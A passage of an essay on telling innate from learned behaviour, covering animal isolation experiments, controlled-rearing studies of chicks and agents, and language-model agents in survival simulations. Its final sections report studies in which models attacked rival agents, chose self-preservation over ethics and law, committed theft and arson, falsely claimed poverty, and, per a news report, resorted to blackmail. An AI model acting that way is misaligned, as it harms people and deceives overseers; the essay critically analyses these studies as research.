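An agent that lives for 100 pulls should therefore explore in the two more variable worlds and never pull the uncertain lever in the first. When payments do vary, one pull is less informative, so exploring requires a longer life. Lange and Sprekeler's trained networks followed the theory closely, exploring where it recommends learning and always choosing the safe lever elsewhere.

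Some behaviour is therefore innate because the world hardly varies, which is the usual explanation. But Lange and Sprekeler also found innate behaviour where learning would have been very valuable if there had been time for it. So an experimenter who finds an instinct can't conclude that it suits every environment the agent might meet. It may only have been the best option for an agent that would die before it could learn anything better.

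The same pattern appeared in agents that moved around a grid of 36 squares. A small reward was always in the same place. A medium reward could be in any of five places and a large one in any of eleven, but neither moved during an agent's life. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to its starting corner and could set out again. Agents trained for short lives walked straight to the small reward every time. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest lives searched for the large one. After finding the large reward, agents took a shorter route to it on later trips, and switched to the small reward when too little time remained to reach the large one.

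Agents trained for one lifespan did worse when the researchers gave them a different one. This matters for experiments that keep agents alive artificially. Switching off starvation gives a norn more time to discover food, and it can use that time because its designers gave it a way of learning that works at any age. An agent that evolved for a short life may have no tendency to explore. It would then repeat the same behaviour however long it was kept alive, and would fail to learn because its ancestors had short lives.

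Near the boundary between learning and not learning, whether an agent learned depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks there that differed only in their random-number seed. Learning had a slight advantage in theory, but some networks never tried the uncertain lever, while the rest explored and learned. An experimenter who tested only one network could have found either a fixed habit or a capable learner, and the average over all 1,000 would have described neither group.

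## Removing the experience: isolation experiments and controlled rearing

An experimenter can also withhold the experience that could teach an agent the behaviour, while leaving its seeds and its ability to learn intact. To test ball play, the experimenter raises a creature in a world without balls and then gives it one. If it immediately plays like an experienced creature, it can't have learned to do so from balls. Biologists used this method on animals long before anyone simulated a creature, and most of their arguments about it apply to agents too.

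### Lorenz, Lehrman and the isolated animal

Konrad Lorenz called the method the deprivation experiment. One of his subjects was the stickleback, a small fish whose males have red bellies and fight each other. *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (Senchuk, 1986) describes how the experimenter raises a stickleback that never sees a red belly, then shows it a red-bellied rival or a painted dummy. If the fish attacked in the way typical of its species, Lorenz concluded that it had innate information about what a rival looks like.

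In 1953 Daniel Lehrman objected that such isolation is never complete, since the animal still moves, and feels and hears itself. Browne's *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* recounts an example that Lehrman cited with approval. The researcher Kuo had explained the pecking of newly hatched chicks as an after-effect of life in the egg, where the embryo's heartbeat makes its head bob. Isolating a chick at hatching would come too late to remove that experience.

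Lorenz's student Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1963) complained that the critics had broadened the meaning of "experience" from learning to any stimulus that acts on the organism. He agreed that no behaviour develops without experience in that wide sense, but said that no ethologist had ever claimed otherwise.

Lorenz made a fuller reply in 1965. According to Browne, he conceded that behaviour itself is never strictly innate. But he denied that isolation had to be total. The experimenter only has to withhold experiences that could supply the specific information in the behaviour. A young bird in a soundproof box gets food, light and exercise, none of which could teach it a tune. If it grows up to sing its species' song, the form of the song must have come from somewhere else. Lorenz thought that information about the environment could reach an animal in only two ways, through natural selection or through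 individual learning. (A simulated agent can also get it from its designer.)

Browne illustrates the first of these routes with a case from the biologist Ernst Mayr. In one stream system on the Olympic Peninsula, in the north-western United States, male sticklebacks turned black about 8,000 years ago. The females there have mated with black males ever since, yet females given a choice picked a red-bellied male five times out of six. They had no opportunity to learn that red males make good mates, so they presumably inherited the preference from ancestors for which it was useful.

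Lorenz's reply seems right in principle, and it makes the experiment more precise because the experimenter has to say which lesson is missing. But the conclusion then depends on knowing every experience that could teach that lesson. A removal test has the same weakness, because its conclusion depends on knowing every seed that could produce the behaviour.

A removal test that leaves a seed in place makes an innate behaviour look learned, while an isolation experiment that leaves in the relevant experience makes a learned behaviour look innate.

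Lorenz also warned against reading too much into a failure. If the isolated stickleback doesn't attack, the experimenter may have withheld "building stones" that the fish needs for normal development, as well as information. Or the test may lack some stimulus that normally sets off the attack. Similarly, a simulated creature raised in an empty room may never have learned to walk up to things, so it may fail to play with a ball because it can't reach it. Raising it with other objects, which it can approach but not hit, would avoid this problem.

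The animal can also learn during the test itself. Lorenz suspected that a stickleback might have innate information only about "red", and learn instantly when it first sees the dummy that the red is on the underside. Animal researchers can try to score only the first response. If an agent learns only by changing its weights, the experimenter can freeze them before the ball appears.

### Experience before birth

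The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb studied ducklings that had hatched in an incubator and never heard a mother duck. They still approached a recording of a mallard mother's call rather than a chicken's. This preference could still depend on experience, because ducklings start to call inside the egg a few days before hatching, so each one hears itself and its neighbours.

Gottlieb muted some embryos before they began calling and kept them away from the sounds of other eggs. After hatching, these ducklings did not reliably prefer the mallard's call to the chicken's. Muted embryos that had heard recordings of duckling calls did show the preference. In later experiments, muted embryos that heard a chicken's call came to prefer it, unless they also heard duckling calls. The embryos' own voices therefore helped them to pick out their species' call and made it harder for them to learn the wrong one.

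Ducklings' preference for the mother's call looked independent of experience because every normal duckling hears and learns from the peeping of embryos. An experimenter listing the experiences that could teach a duckling about its mother could easily omit this peeping, since it is not a mother's call.

Senchuk imagined a harder case, in which red spots appear on the inside of an eggshell and the embryo learns to peck at them. After hatching, the chick pecks at small red seeds the first time it sees them. A researcher who began the isolation experiment at hatching would classify the pecking as innate. Removing the spots from the egg would show that the chick had to learn it.

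Lorenz answered cases like this with what he jokingly called the "innate schoolmarm". He argued that if the genes arrange for the embryo to be taught, natural selection is still the source of the information. Senchuk replied by supposing that the spots appear only when the temperature outside the egg is within a certain range. That temperature might also determine whether there are red seeds or insects to eat. In that case the embryo has learned something about the world outside, and it is no longer clear whether the information comes from natural selection or from the environment.

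Senchuk admits that the example is far-fetched, but norns in *Creatures 3*, which dream in the egg, come close to it. If a norn isolated from food at hatching later ate when hungry, it wouldn't have learned this from food. It would still have learned it, though, from rehearsals in the egg that its genes (and so its designers) had specified.

In a simulation, the experimenter can check for such learning by isolating the agent from the moment the program creates it and logging everything that changes its brain from then on, which a biologist cannot do with an egg.

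### Agents that learned to stay together

Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues at Indiana University have combined isolation experiments on animals and agents. They use controlled rearing, which means raising an animal or agent in an environment where the experimenter chooses every input. One of their questions is why animals form groups such as flocks and shoals.

The usual models of flocking treat each animal as a point that follows fixed rules about its neighbours' positions, without learning. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, left out such rules and gave their agents no reward from the outside world. Ten agents with birdlike bodies shared a large white room. Each saw the room as a 96-by-96-pixel image from a camera on its head, and could move forwards or backwards, turn, or stay still. Their networks started with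 different random weights.

Curiosity supplied the reward. One part of each agent's brain, the world model, reduced each image to a short list of numbers and predicted how they would change after the agent's next action. The same part also learned to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken, so that the numbers would reflect things its own movements affected. The agent's reward at each step was:

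reward = 0.1 × prediction error − cost of the movement

The penalty was 0.001 for a step forward, 0.01 for a step backward and 0.0005 for a turn. Ignoring later rewards, a step forward was therefore worth taking if it raised the prediction error by more than 0.01. In a plain white room, the other agents were the hardest things to predict, so Lee and colleagues expected curiosity to draw the agents together.

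The agents trained for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The researchers then switched learning off and measured how close together the agents stayed, using the nearest neighbour index. This is the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour, divided by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. For ten agents in a room of 60 by 60 units, ignoring the effect of the walls, the expected distance is:

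0.5 × √(3,600 ÷ 10) ≈ 9.5 units

An index of 1 means random scatter, and an index near 0 means a tight cluster. In the first experiment the agents averaged 0.22, or a distance of about 2 units. Their bodies had a radius of 1.2, so they were practically touching.

The second experiment changed the lighting after training, shifting the light's angle by up to 90 degrees or setting its brightness to between a quarter and twice the original level. The agents still grouped much more than random movers did, so they had learned more than one fixed image of their companions.

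Lee and colleagues built a fenced field with grass, trees and mountains, and ran an isolation experiment in it. They raised ten agents together and another ten without companions, then tested each set of ten together.

| Place | Agents | Nearest neighbour index |
|---|---|---|
| White room | Raised together | 0.22 |
| White room | Random movements | 0.85 |
| Field | Raised together | 0.40 |
| Field | Raised without companions | 1.19 |
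| Field | Random movements | 0.96 |

The agents raised without companions largely ignored each other and spread out slightly more than they would by chance. This is good evidence that the agents raised with companions had learned to group from living with them, since both sets had the same kind of brain, body and reward. It doesn't show that they needed companions in particular. Raising a third set with a box that moves unpredictably would test whether any lively object is enough for them to learn to group.

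In the fourth experiment, agents formed groups whether their networks were small, medium or large, and whether their vision was sharper or blurrier. The only agents that failed to group were those whose curiosity reward was cut to a tenth of its usual strength. Lee and colleagues conclude that curiosity plays a key role, which is plausible. But the cut also made the penalty for moving ten times as large relative to the curiosity reward, so these agents may have had too little reason to move. Repeating the test without the movement penalty would show whether this explains the failure.

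In the fifth, each agent grew up alone with one moving object and later chose between that object and another that differed in colour or shape. This imitates tests of imprinting, the process by which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees early in life. The agents spent more than half their time with the familiar object in every condition.

The significance tests in these experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. In the first experiment, for example, Lee and colleagues compared 50 test episodes of trained agents with 50 of random ones, but all the trained episodes came from the same ten agents, which had grown up in one room, so they sampled only one colony. The fourth experiment makes up for much of this weakness, because nearly every new version of the brain produced grouping again.

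### The parts that were built in

Lee and colleagues conclude that two general learning mechanisms, reinforcement learning and curiosity, are enough to produce grouping. Their agents also had ready-made movements, a forward-facing camera and a network layout suited to images, and were penalised ten times as heavily for backing away as for advancing. The penalty slightly favours approach over retreat, but none of these features is a rule about companions.

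Curiosity is harder to classify. Curious agents respond to all unpredictable things alike, and in this world the least predictable things were their companions. The effect of curiosity therefore depended on the environment, much as the usefulness of a compass to the simulated foragers depended on the shape of their island. In a room with a flickering screen, the same agents might have gathered around the screen, or ignored each other to watch it.

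Stopping the agents' learning before the test matters most for the imprinting result. An agent that seeks the unpredictable should eventually lose interest in a familiar object and go to the new one. It prefers the familiar object at the test only because the researchers stopped its learning before it lost interest. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that agents that keep learning continue to seek unpredictable experiences.

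Ending the learning period favours approaching the familiar object over the rival behaviour, approaching the new one. The cut-off is therefore a seed for imprinting. Including it is reasonable, since real chicks also imprint only during a short period after hatching, but it should be counted as a third ingredient.

### Chicks and agents in the same chamber

To compare agents with animals fairly, the researchers have to give both the same experience. Newborn chicks suit this because they can walk and feed themselves on their first day. The researchers hatch them in darkness and move each one to a chamber where two screens show the only objects it ever sees. They also build a digital twin, a virtual copy of the chamber in which agents see the same things. If the chicks and agents develop differently, the cause should be a difference they started with. This resembles Northcott and Piccinini's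 comparison, which changes the starting make-up and keeps the environment the same.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared artificial agents with chicks that had spent their first week with a single object. The object rocked back and forth, so the chicks saw it only from a limited range of angles. The researchers raised 312 agents in copies of the chicks' chambers, using three kinds of curiosity reward. Given a choice between the object and a blank screen, all the chicks preferred the object and spent an average of 88 per cent of their time near it. Only 37 per cent of the agents developed a preference for it. Agents with the best reward spent an average of 67 per cent of their time near the object, while those with the worst spent 50 per cent, which is chance.

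A second test showed the familiar object from new angles, beside an unfamiliar object from the old angle. Pixel by pixel, the unfamiliar object was often the closer match to the original view of the familiar one. Even so, 87 per cent of the chicks recognised their own object. Among the agents, 5 per cent recognised it and 21 per cent preferred the unfamiliar one.

Pak and colleagues may be too generous in taking the successful 5 per cent of agents as proof that machines can learn this task. They counted a chick as successful if its preference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and if they judged agents the same way, a few per cent would pass by luck.

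In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) tested whether chicks and agents can separate an object from its background. During rearing, each chick or agent saw one rotating object on one background and never saw either without the other. A learner could therefore have remembered the object, the background or the combination. To separate these possibilities, the test trials paired the familiar object with a new one on different backgrounds.

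| Familiar object shown on | New object shown on | Choice if the learner knows the object | Choice if it relies on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar background | New background | Familiar object | Familiar object |
| New background | Familiar background | Familiar object | New object |
| Familiar background | Familiar background | Familiar object | No preference |
| New background | New background | Familiar object | No preference |

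The chicks chose the familiar object well above chance in all four conditions. None of the agents solved the task, which every chick did. When both objects were on the same kind of background, the standard agents chose at random. Garimella and colleagues tried larger networks, a simulated retina that responds to movement, a network with short-term memory and ten times as much training. They also tried vision systems that others had already trained on huge image collections. All of these agents still depended on the background.

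These agents had more help than the curious ones, because their reward was the share of their field of view that the object filled. An agent earned 0.25 per step when the object took up a quarter of its view. The program that calculated this reward needed the object's location. The agents learned to approach the object, but this is not evidence of spontaneous imprinting, because the designers rewarded them for doing so.

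The agents failed on new backgrounds even though some of the ready-trained vision systems separated the object from its background internally. Garimella and colleagues therefore suspect that the agents' problem was in choosing which features to use. During rearing, the agents earned as much reward for heading for the background as for heading for the object. The chicks had the same opportunity to rely on the background but didn't.

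The comparison supports the conclusion that chicks bring something to the chamber that these agents lacked, but not that chicks have an innate ability to pick out objects. Chicks may tend to group things that move together, as the researchers suggest. The difference could also come from something that develops before hatching, or from the chicks' other needs, such as hunger and warmth, because the agents' chamber matched only what the chicks saw.

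### A world where hidden objects teleport

Withholding an experience shows whether a behaviour can start without it, while giving an animal the opposite experience shows how firmly the behaviour is fixed. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods to study object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when they are out of sight.

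In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with one virtual object and never saw one thing pass behind another; the researchers fed them from transparent troughs. In the test, the object they had imprinted on moved behind one of two screens and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the first minute. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and moved away with the object hidden behind it, and seven of the eight still went to the correct screen.

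This is a standard isolation experiment, and its result fits two explanations. Chicks may hatch with a fixed expectation that objects persist, or with a provisional one that experience could change. In an ordinary world, chicks would behave the same way under either explanation, because experience keeps confirming the expectation.

The second experiment separated them by raising four chicks in an unnatural world where the object always went behind one screen and reappeared from behind the other. Four more chicks saw the natural version. Both worlds were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events. In the test the screens stayed up, so the chicks got no further information. All eight chicks spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared.

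A simple calculation shows why this is a demanding test. Suppose a chick's initial expectation counts for as much as s observed events. After n events that all contradict it, the chick's confidence that the object is where it disappeared would be:

s ÷ (s + n)

With no experience, n is zero and the confidence is 100 per cent whether s is 5 or 5 million, so the first kind of experiment can't measure s. After 3,000 contrary events, confidence in an expectation worth 100 events would have fallen to about 3 per cent. To keep it above one half, the expectation would have to be worth more than 3,000 events. Since the two groups of chicks behaved almost identically, it is more likely that they hardly learned from these events.

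The experiment used only four chicks per world. The researchers collected an average of 1,661 trials from each chick, so they measured each one's preference precisely, but if every chick were equally likely to favour either screen, all four from the unnatural world would favour the natural one about 6 per cent of the time. Some kinds of experience can also weaken the expectation. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence.

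Wood and colleagues interpret the result as a bias in how chicks learn, perhaps created by spontaneous activity in the eye before hatching. *Woods new preprint on object permanence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the result may have nothing to do with learning. An old part of the brain, which in mammals helps turn the eyes and head towards anything important, may keep track of where something worth approaching was last seen and send the chick there. If so, a chick could have learned where the object would reappear and still have gone to the other screen.

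A commenter on the post proposed a useful test. The imprinted object goes behind the first screen, then a second object comes out from behind that screen and goes behind the second screen. If chicks are drawn to the second screen, they are probably following movement rather than keeping track of the imprinted object.

The same kind of reversal is easy to arrange for simulated creatures. In the browser game, the experimenter could make hitting a ball increase boredom instead of relieving it. If creatures went on hitting balls all their lives, reward couldn't be sustaining the habit. If they stopped, they might still have been born with a weak tendency to hit balls that the bad experience overcame. So the experimenter also needs the world without balls to find out how play starts.

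The curious agents would probably not behave like the chicks, because both worlds were equally predictable and a reward for prediction error does not favour objects that stay where they disappeared. If agents raised in the unnatural world learned its rule as easily as others learned the natural one, that would be another difference from chicks, and a more informative one than a lower score.

### Flexible brains or many weak biases

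In *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* (2026), the Woods argue that the main source of structure is the body. They propose that brains are general-purpose learners and that stable body parts, such as the retina and the muscles, shape the information from which brains learn. In their account, the body also generates activity before birth that gives the brain its first organisation. Object perception, which many researchers consider innate, then develops automatically from experience.

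In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Justin Wood reports that later networks, raised on what chicks see in their chambers, developed the same object recognition skills as chicks simply by reducing their prediction errors. He calls the networks blank slates, but a network with a layout and a learning rule isn't blank, as Marcus argued about AlphaGo Zero.

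In *Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience* (2026), Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort assume that newborns have many inborn preferences and use a model to explain why each should be weak. A chick with a strong attraction to red would follow its mother, but also any other red object. If it instead had weak attractions to red, upward movement and face-like patterns, it would approach only when several of these occurred together.

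To illustrate the advantage with invented numbers, suppose that each of these three cues appears independently, 80 per cent of the time for a hen and 10 per cent of the time for any other object.

| Cues needed before the chick approaches | Chance of approaching the hen | Chance of approaching another object |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% |

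In the model, a chick that responds to a single cue approaches more than a quarter of the irrelevant objects around it. Requiring two cues cuts these mistakes by about 90%, and the chick still usually finds the hen. The model also predicts that evolved biases should favour cues that are common in the target but rare elsewhere, and that having several of them helps most in cluttered surroundings. According to *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (Queen Mary University of London, 2026), this would explain why biologists keep finding newborn preferences that are widespread but weak and short-lived.

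*When shapes are more than shapes* lists several such preferences that researchers found in chicks with no visual experience, including attractions to face-like patterns, to the way animals move and to shapes that start moving by themselves. Given a choice between an intact stuffed hen and one with its parts scrambled, these chicks go to the intact one, and *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects* notes that this holds across breeds.

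Biases also affect what chicks learn. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025) let chicks imprint on an object of one colour and then offered them other colours. Chicks raised with one shade of red sometimes preferred a different red, whereas an unbiased learner should prefer the original colour. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first shade was not the one the chicks had initially found most attractive.

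On the evidence so far, Versace and de Bivort have the better account of what chicks approach. Before hatching, spontaneous activity in the retina forms patches that move along continuous paths. This might well prepare a brain to see objects, but it is much harder to see how it could produce a preference for a hen over a scrambled hen. Agents also fail on new backgrounds, which is a problem for the claim that a flexible brain is enough, at least for the brains researchers have tried. In a conference abstract, Samantha Wood (2026) makes the more defensible claim that such abilities can emerge from flexible brains in structured bodies.

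Part of the disagreement is about where to look for a bias. If the chick's eye responded especially strongly to red, the Woods could credit the body and Versace and de Bivort could call it an inborn bias. A digital twin could help with the rest. The researchers could give agents only simulated retinal activity, with no view of the world, and then offer them the stuffed hen and the scrambled one. If the agents chose the hen, the body's own activity would be a plausible source of the preference. They would need to repeat the test at several ages, because some of these preferences last only briefly in chicks, as Queen Mary University of London's *Natural preferences behind early social interactions in newborns are timed* reports.

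### From agents back to animals

Even a perfect match between agents and chicks would not show how chicks acquire grouping behaviour. Agents can learn to group, but the points in older models also form flocks by following fixed, built-in rules, so a flock is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

To choose between the models, researchers need observations that the models predict differently, such as how much individuals vary. Pak and colleagues found that agents with the same learning mechanism, raised in the same chamber, developed very different preferences, while the chicks all became attached to their object. This suggests that these agents lack something that keeps development consistent from chick to chick.

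Lee and colleagues' agents learned to approach companions if they had grown up with them, while those raised in isolation ignored other agents. By contrast, a chick hatched in darkness that has never seen another bird still walks towards a stuffed hen. Curiosity may strengthen a chick's attachment once it has found its mother, but the chick is already disposed to approach her.

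## Agents built on language models

An agent that runs on a language model is much harder to treat as inexperienced than a chick hatched in darkness, which has never seen another bird. The model has already been trained on many human accounts of hunger, danger, bargaining and revenge.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text, usually on a large part of the internet. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. When the model controls a simulated creature, a program sends it a prompt at every step describing the rules and the creature's situation, then turns the reply into an action. The model's weights normally stay the same throughout the simulation, so the agent can learn only from notes and records that the program copies into later prompts.

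If an agent built on a language model shares its food on its first day, the behaviour is innate in the sense used here. The model learned about sharing from human text, but the agent learned nothing about it in its own lifetime. The agent starts life with the results of that training, just as Feng and colleagues' walkers inherited trained layers.

In agents built on language models, the seeds of a behaviour can be in the prompt, the simulation's rules or the model's weights. The prompt may state a goal, assign a role or contain a word such as "die". The rules determine which actions exist and what resources each one uses. The seeds in the weights come from the training data. An experimenter can rewrite the prompt or the rules in an afternoon, but removing training text means training a new model.

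*The Energy Society* (Hansen, 2026) shows how much the rules can affect agents' behaviour. Its agents spend energy whenever they generate text, earn it by completing jobs, and shut down when they run out. Under cooperative incentives, they donated energy to reactivate others, and sometimes shut down as a result. Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that the models were altruistic.

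### Survival behaviour without a survival goal

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, left the goal out of the prompt. They based their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. Their agents lived on a 30 by 30 grid and saw only the cells around them. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reproducing used 150. A food source supplied 50 units, and agents died when their energy ran out. Agents could also send messages, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

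Masumori and Ikegami tested reproduction only with GPT-4o-mini, in a world with plenty of food and no attacking or sharing. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough energy, while some built up more energy first. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce, but "reproduce" was one of only six moves agents could choose from. An agent choosing at random would reproduce about once in every six turns when it had enough energy, so exponential growth alone is weak evidence of a drive.

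In a second world, with attacking and sharing restored and a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and occasionally attacked. GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and shared little.

Two harsher tests of eight models produced the most striking results. In one, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere, so killing the other could only postpone death. The researchers also ran this test with an extra sentence to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In the other test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, either by a safe path or through poison that would soon kill it.

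| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared | Shared, "game" prompt | Went for treasure, safe path | Went for treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
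| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The results appear to come from six trials per model and prompt, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the standard deviations for sharing also fit that number. GPT-4o's 83 per cent would then be five attacks in six trials, and the true rate could plausibly lie between about 44 and 97 per cent. Even if the extra sentence in the "game" prompt had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed drop from five attacks to one would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

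Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models showed some form of survival-oriented behaviour, and that it came from training on human text. All the models looked for food, but GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared in the scarcity test, and it walked into the poison every time. The poison test is also ambiguous. Models that always went ahead advanced about 7 cells on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, which suggests that they died before reaching the treasure. An agent that turned back may have been protecting itself, or it may have worked out that it couldn't fetch the treasure if it died.

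### What remains when the goal is gone

Leaving out the goal removes the direct instruction to stay alive. But the prompt still states that an agent without energy will "die", and that it can "attack and kill" others "to get their energy", so the prompt supplies both the action and a motive for it. At each step the agent also receives a status report listing its parent, its descendants, the number of steps it has survived and the names of its attackers. The reply form has a line for choosing a victim.

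The researchers tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and found similar behaviour. This is a useful check on one phrase, but a more thorough version would describe energy as a counter, death as the end of the session, and attacking as a transfer that ends another agent's session. If the killings stopped, the original wording had probably prompted the model to continue a familiar kind of story. If they continued, that explanation would be less likely, though the rules would still favour taking energy.

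An experimenter could also borrow the idea of an unnatural world from the chick experiments and make agents die when they have too much energy. If an agent understood this rule and still hoarded food, it would be acting on a habit from its training, since nothing in its new world rewards hoarding.

Removing the list of actions from a test can introduce a stronger cue for the behaviour being tested. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) first gave models two specific actions to choose from under threat of being shut down or otherwise failing to survive. It then replaced the actions with a general choice between obeying ethics and the law and prioritising self-preservation, and let the models work out what to do next. Most models chose the risky option more often than before. The models came up with harmful actions that nobody had listed, but the new choice had explicitly named self-preservation.

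### Different models in the same world

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), survival was explicitly part of the agents' goal. The researchers put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days, with over 120 tools for actions such as talking, voting and publishing. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The characters, rules and starting resources were the same in every town.

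The prompt contained the warning "YOU WILL DIE" and an ultimate goal that began with living and thriving. It also contained cues for violence. Agents had a need called influence, which they could satisfy by writing good blog posts or by asserting dominance, for example through punching or intimidation. A reminder that violence was criminal followed immediately. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict". Akkil and colleagues also included ready-made tools for theft and arson to create moral dilemmas.

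| Model | Alive after 15 days, own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in their own town. The Claude agents had the same prompt and tools but committed none, so the seeds in the prompt weren't enough to produce crime with every model. This is again Northcott and Piccinini's comparison, and it supports attributing the difference between the towns to the models.

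The comparison doesn't show which part of a model was responsible, because the four models differ in training text, later training, size and default settings. It also doesn't show that Gemini agents would have turned to crime without a prompt that encouraged it. To find out, the researchers would have to remove the passage about dominance and the conflict-seeking roles, then run both models again. If crime disappeared from the Gemini town, that would show that the crime had depended on both the prompt and the model.

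The towns' environments were also the same only at the start, because the agents' actions soon changed one another's surroundings. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours and the victim hit back at once. A slightly greater readiness to punch could therefore have led to a feud that affected everyone. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad outcome, which makes a fluke less likely, but the figures come from one representative run of each. They also say the results shouldn't be read as causal claims about the models. Putting a single agent of each model among identical scripted neighbours would better measure each model's own tendencies.

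Neighbours may have affected how agents behaved in the mixed town. Kade, a Claude agent, had a clean record over 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade threatened the arsonist and stole from it twice. The tenfold drop among Grok agents is harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them, but only three of the ten characters ran on Grok in the mixed town. The choice of characters may explain part of the drop, so the fair comparison is with the same three in the all-Grok town.

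The ranking of models also depends on the behaviour. The researchers checked what agents said against payment records and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town of agents claiming to be poor while they still had credits, more than in any other town.

### Were TerraLingua's behaviours designed?

TerraLingua is a simulated world in which language-model agents eat, reproduce, die and leave written objects for later generations. The company Cognizant opened it to the public in the summer of 2026. A week later, Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) described robbery, a religion, a poetry movement and a culture of compulsory breeding, and stated that "None of these behaviors were designed".

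Cognizant's claim may be true in the narrow sense that nobody wrote a rule for these behaviours. But the religion grew from a satirical scripture that Cognizant itself had planted. The robber was named bad_troll, and the prompts published with the research paper, *TerraLingua* (2026), give an agent its name before any other information about itself. *TerraLingua* also lists eight inherited personality traits, including dominance and "fertility", a drive to reproduce. At least one agent in the public world had a fertility score, which is an obvious candidate for the source of the breeding culture. The poetry is the best evidence for Cognizant's claim because the agent that started it had a name but no personality traits, although its model had presumably been trained on many poems.

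The paper's experiments test the claim better than these stories do. The researchers ran each condition five times, starting with 20 agents and continuing for up to 3,000 steps, and in most conditions they changed one factor at a time. In the standard version, the prompt ended with a statement that the agents had no set goal and could explore, survive, cooperate, compete or fight.

| Condition | Average duration (steps) | Written objects per agent |
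|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Closing remark removed | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Closing remark encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Agents can't see existing objects | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Without the closing remark, a few sentences at the end of the prompt, agents wrote less than half as much, although their populations lasted about as long. Agents encouraged to create wrote far more but neglected food and reproduction, and soon died out. The closing remark was therefore a strong cause of writing but not the only one, because agents still wrote some without it.

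Hiding existing objects works more like an isolation experiment. The agents could still write, but they couldn't read what others had written. They built up less collective memory, divided their work less, and produced only short chains of texts that built on earlier ones. This is good evidence that the shared culture depended on experience within the world, even if the ability to write came from outside it.

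Energy sharing and other altruistic acts appeared in every condition, including the one without personality traits. *TerraLingua* links this cooperative bias to the training that makes models helpful and harmless, and the researchers had added traits such as dominance partly to counteract it. The explanation is plausible, but all these runs used the same model. Repeating them with a version that hadn't had this training would test the explanation. The researchers never removed the personality traits and the closing remark at the same time, so either could have made up for the loss of the other, as the simpler rewards did in Avida.

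### Taking text out of the training data

None of these experiments removes what a model learned from its training text. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) discusses a thought experiment that would, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed to his then colleague Ilya Sutskever. Developers would train a model on text that never mentioned consciousness and see whether something like consciousness still emerged. This is a removal test with the training text as the seed.

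Developers sometimes attribute a model's behaviour to its training text without running a removal test. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, after a Claude model resorted to blackmail in an experiment, Anthropic said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. To confirm this, Anthropic would have to train a model without that text and repeat the experiment.

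In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this on a smaller scale, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. For one model, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or portrayed other non-human intelligences negatively, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems behaving badly or well.

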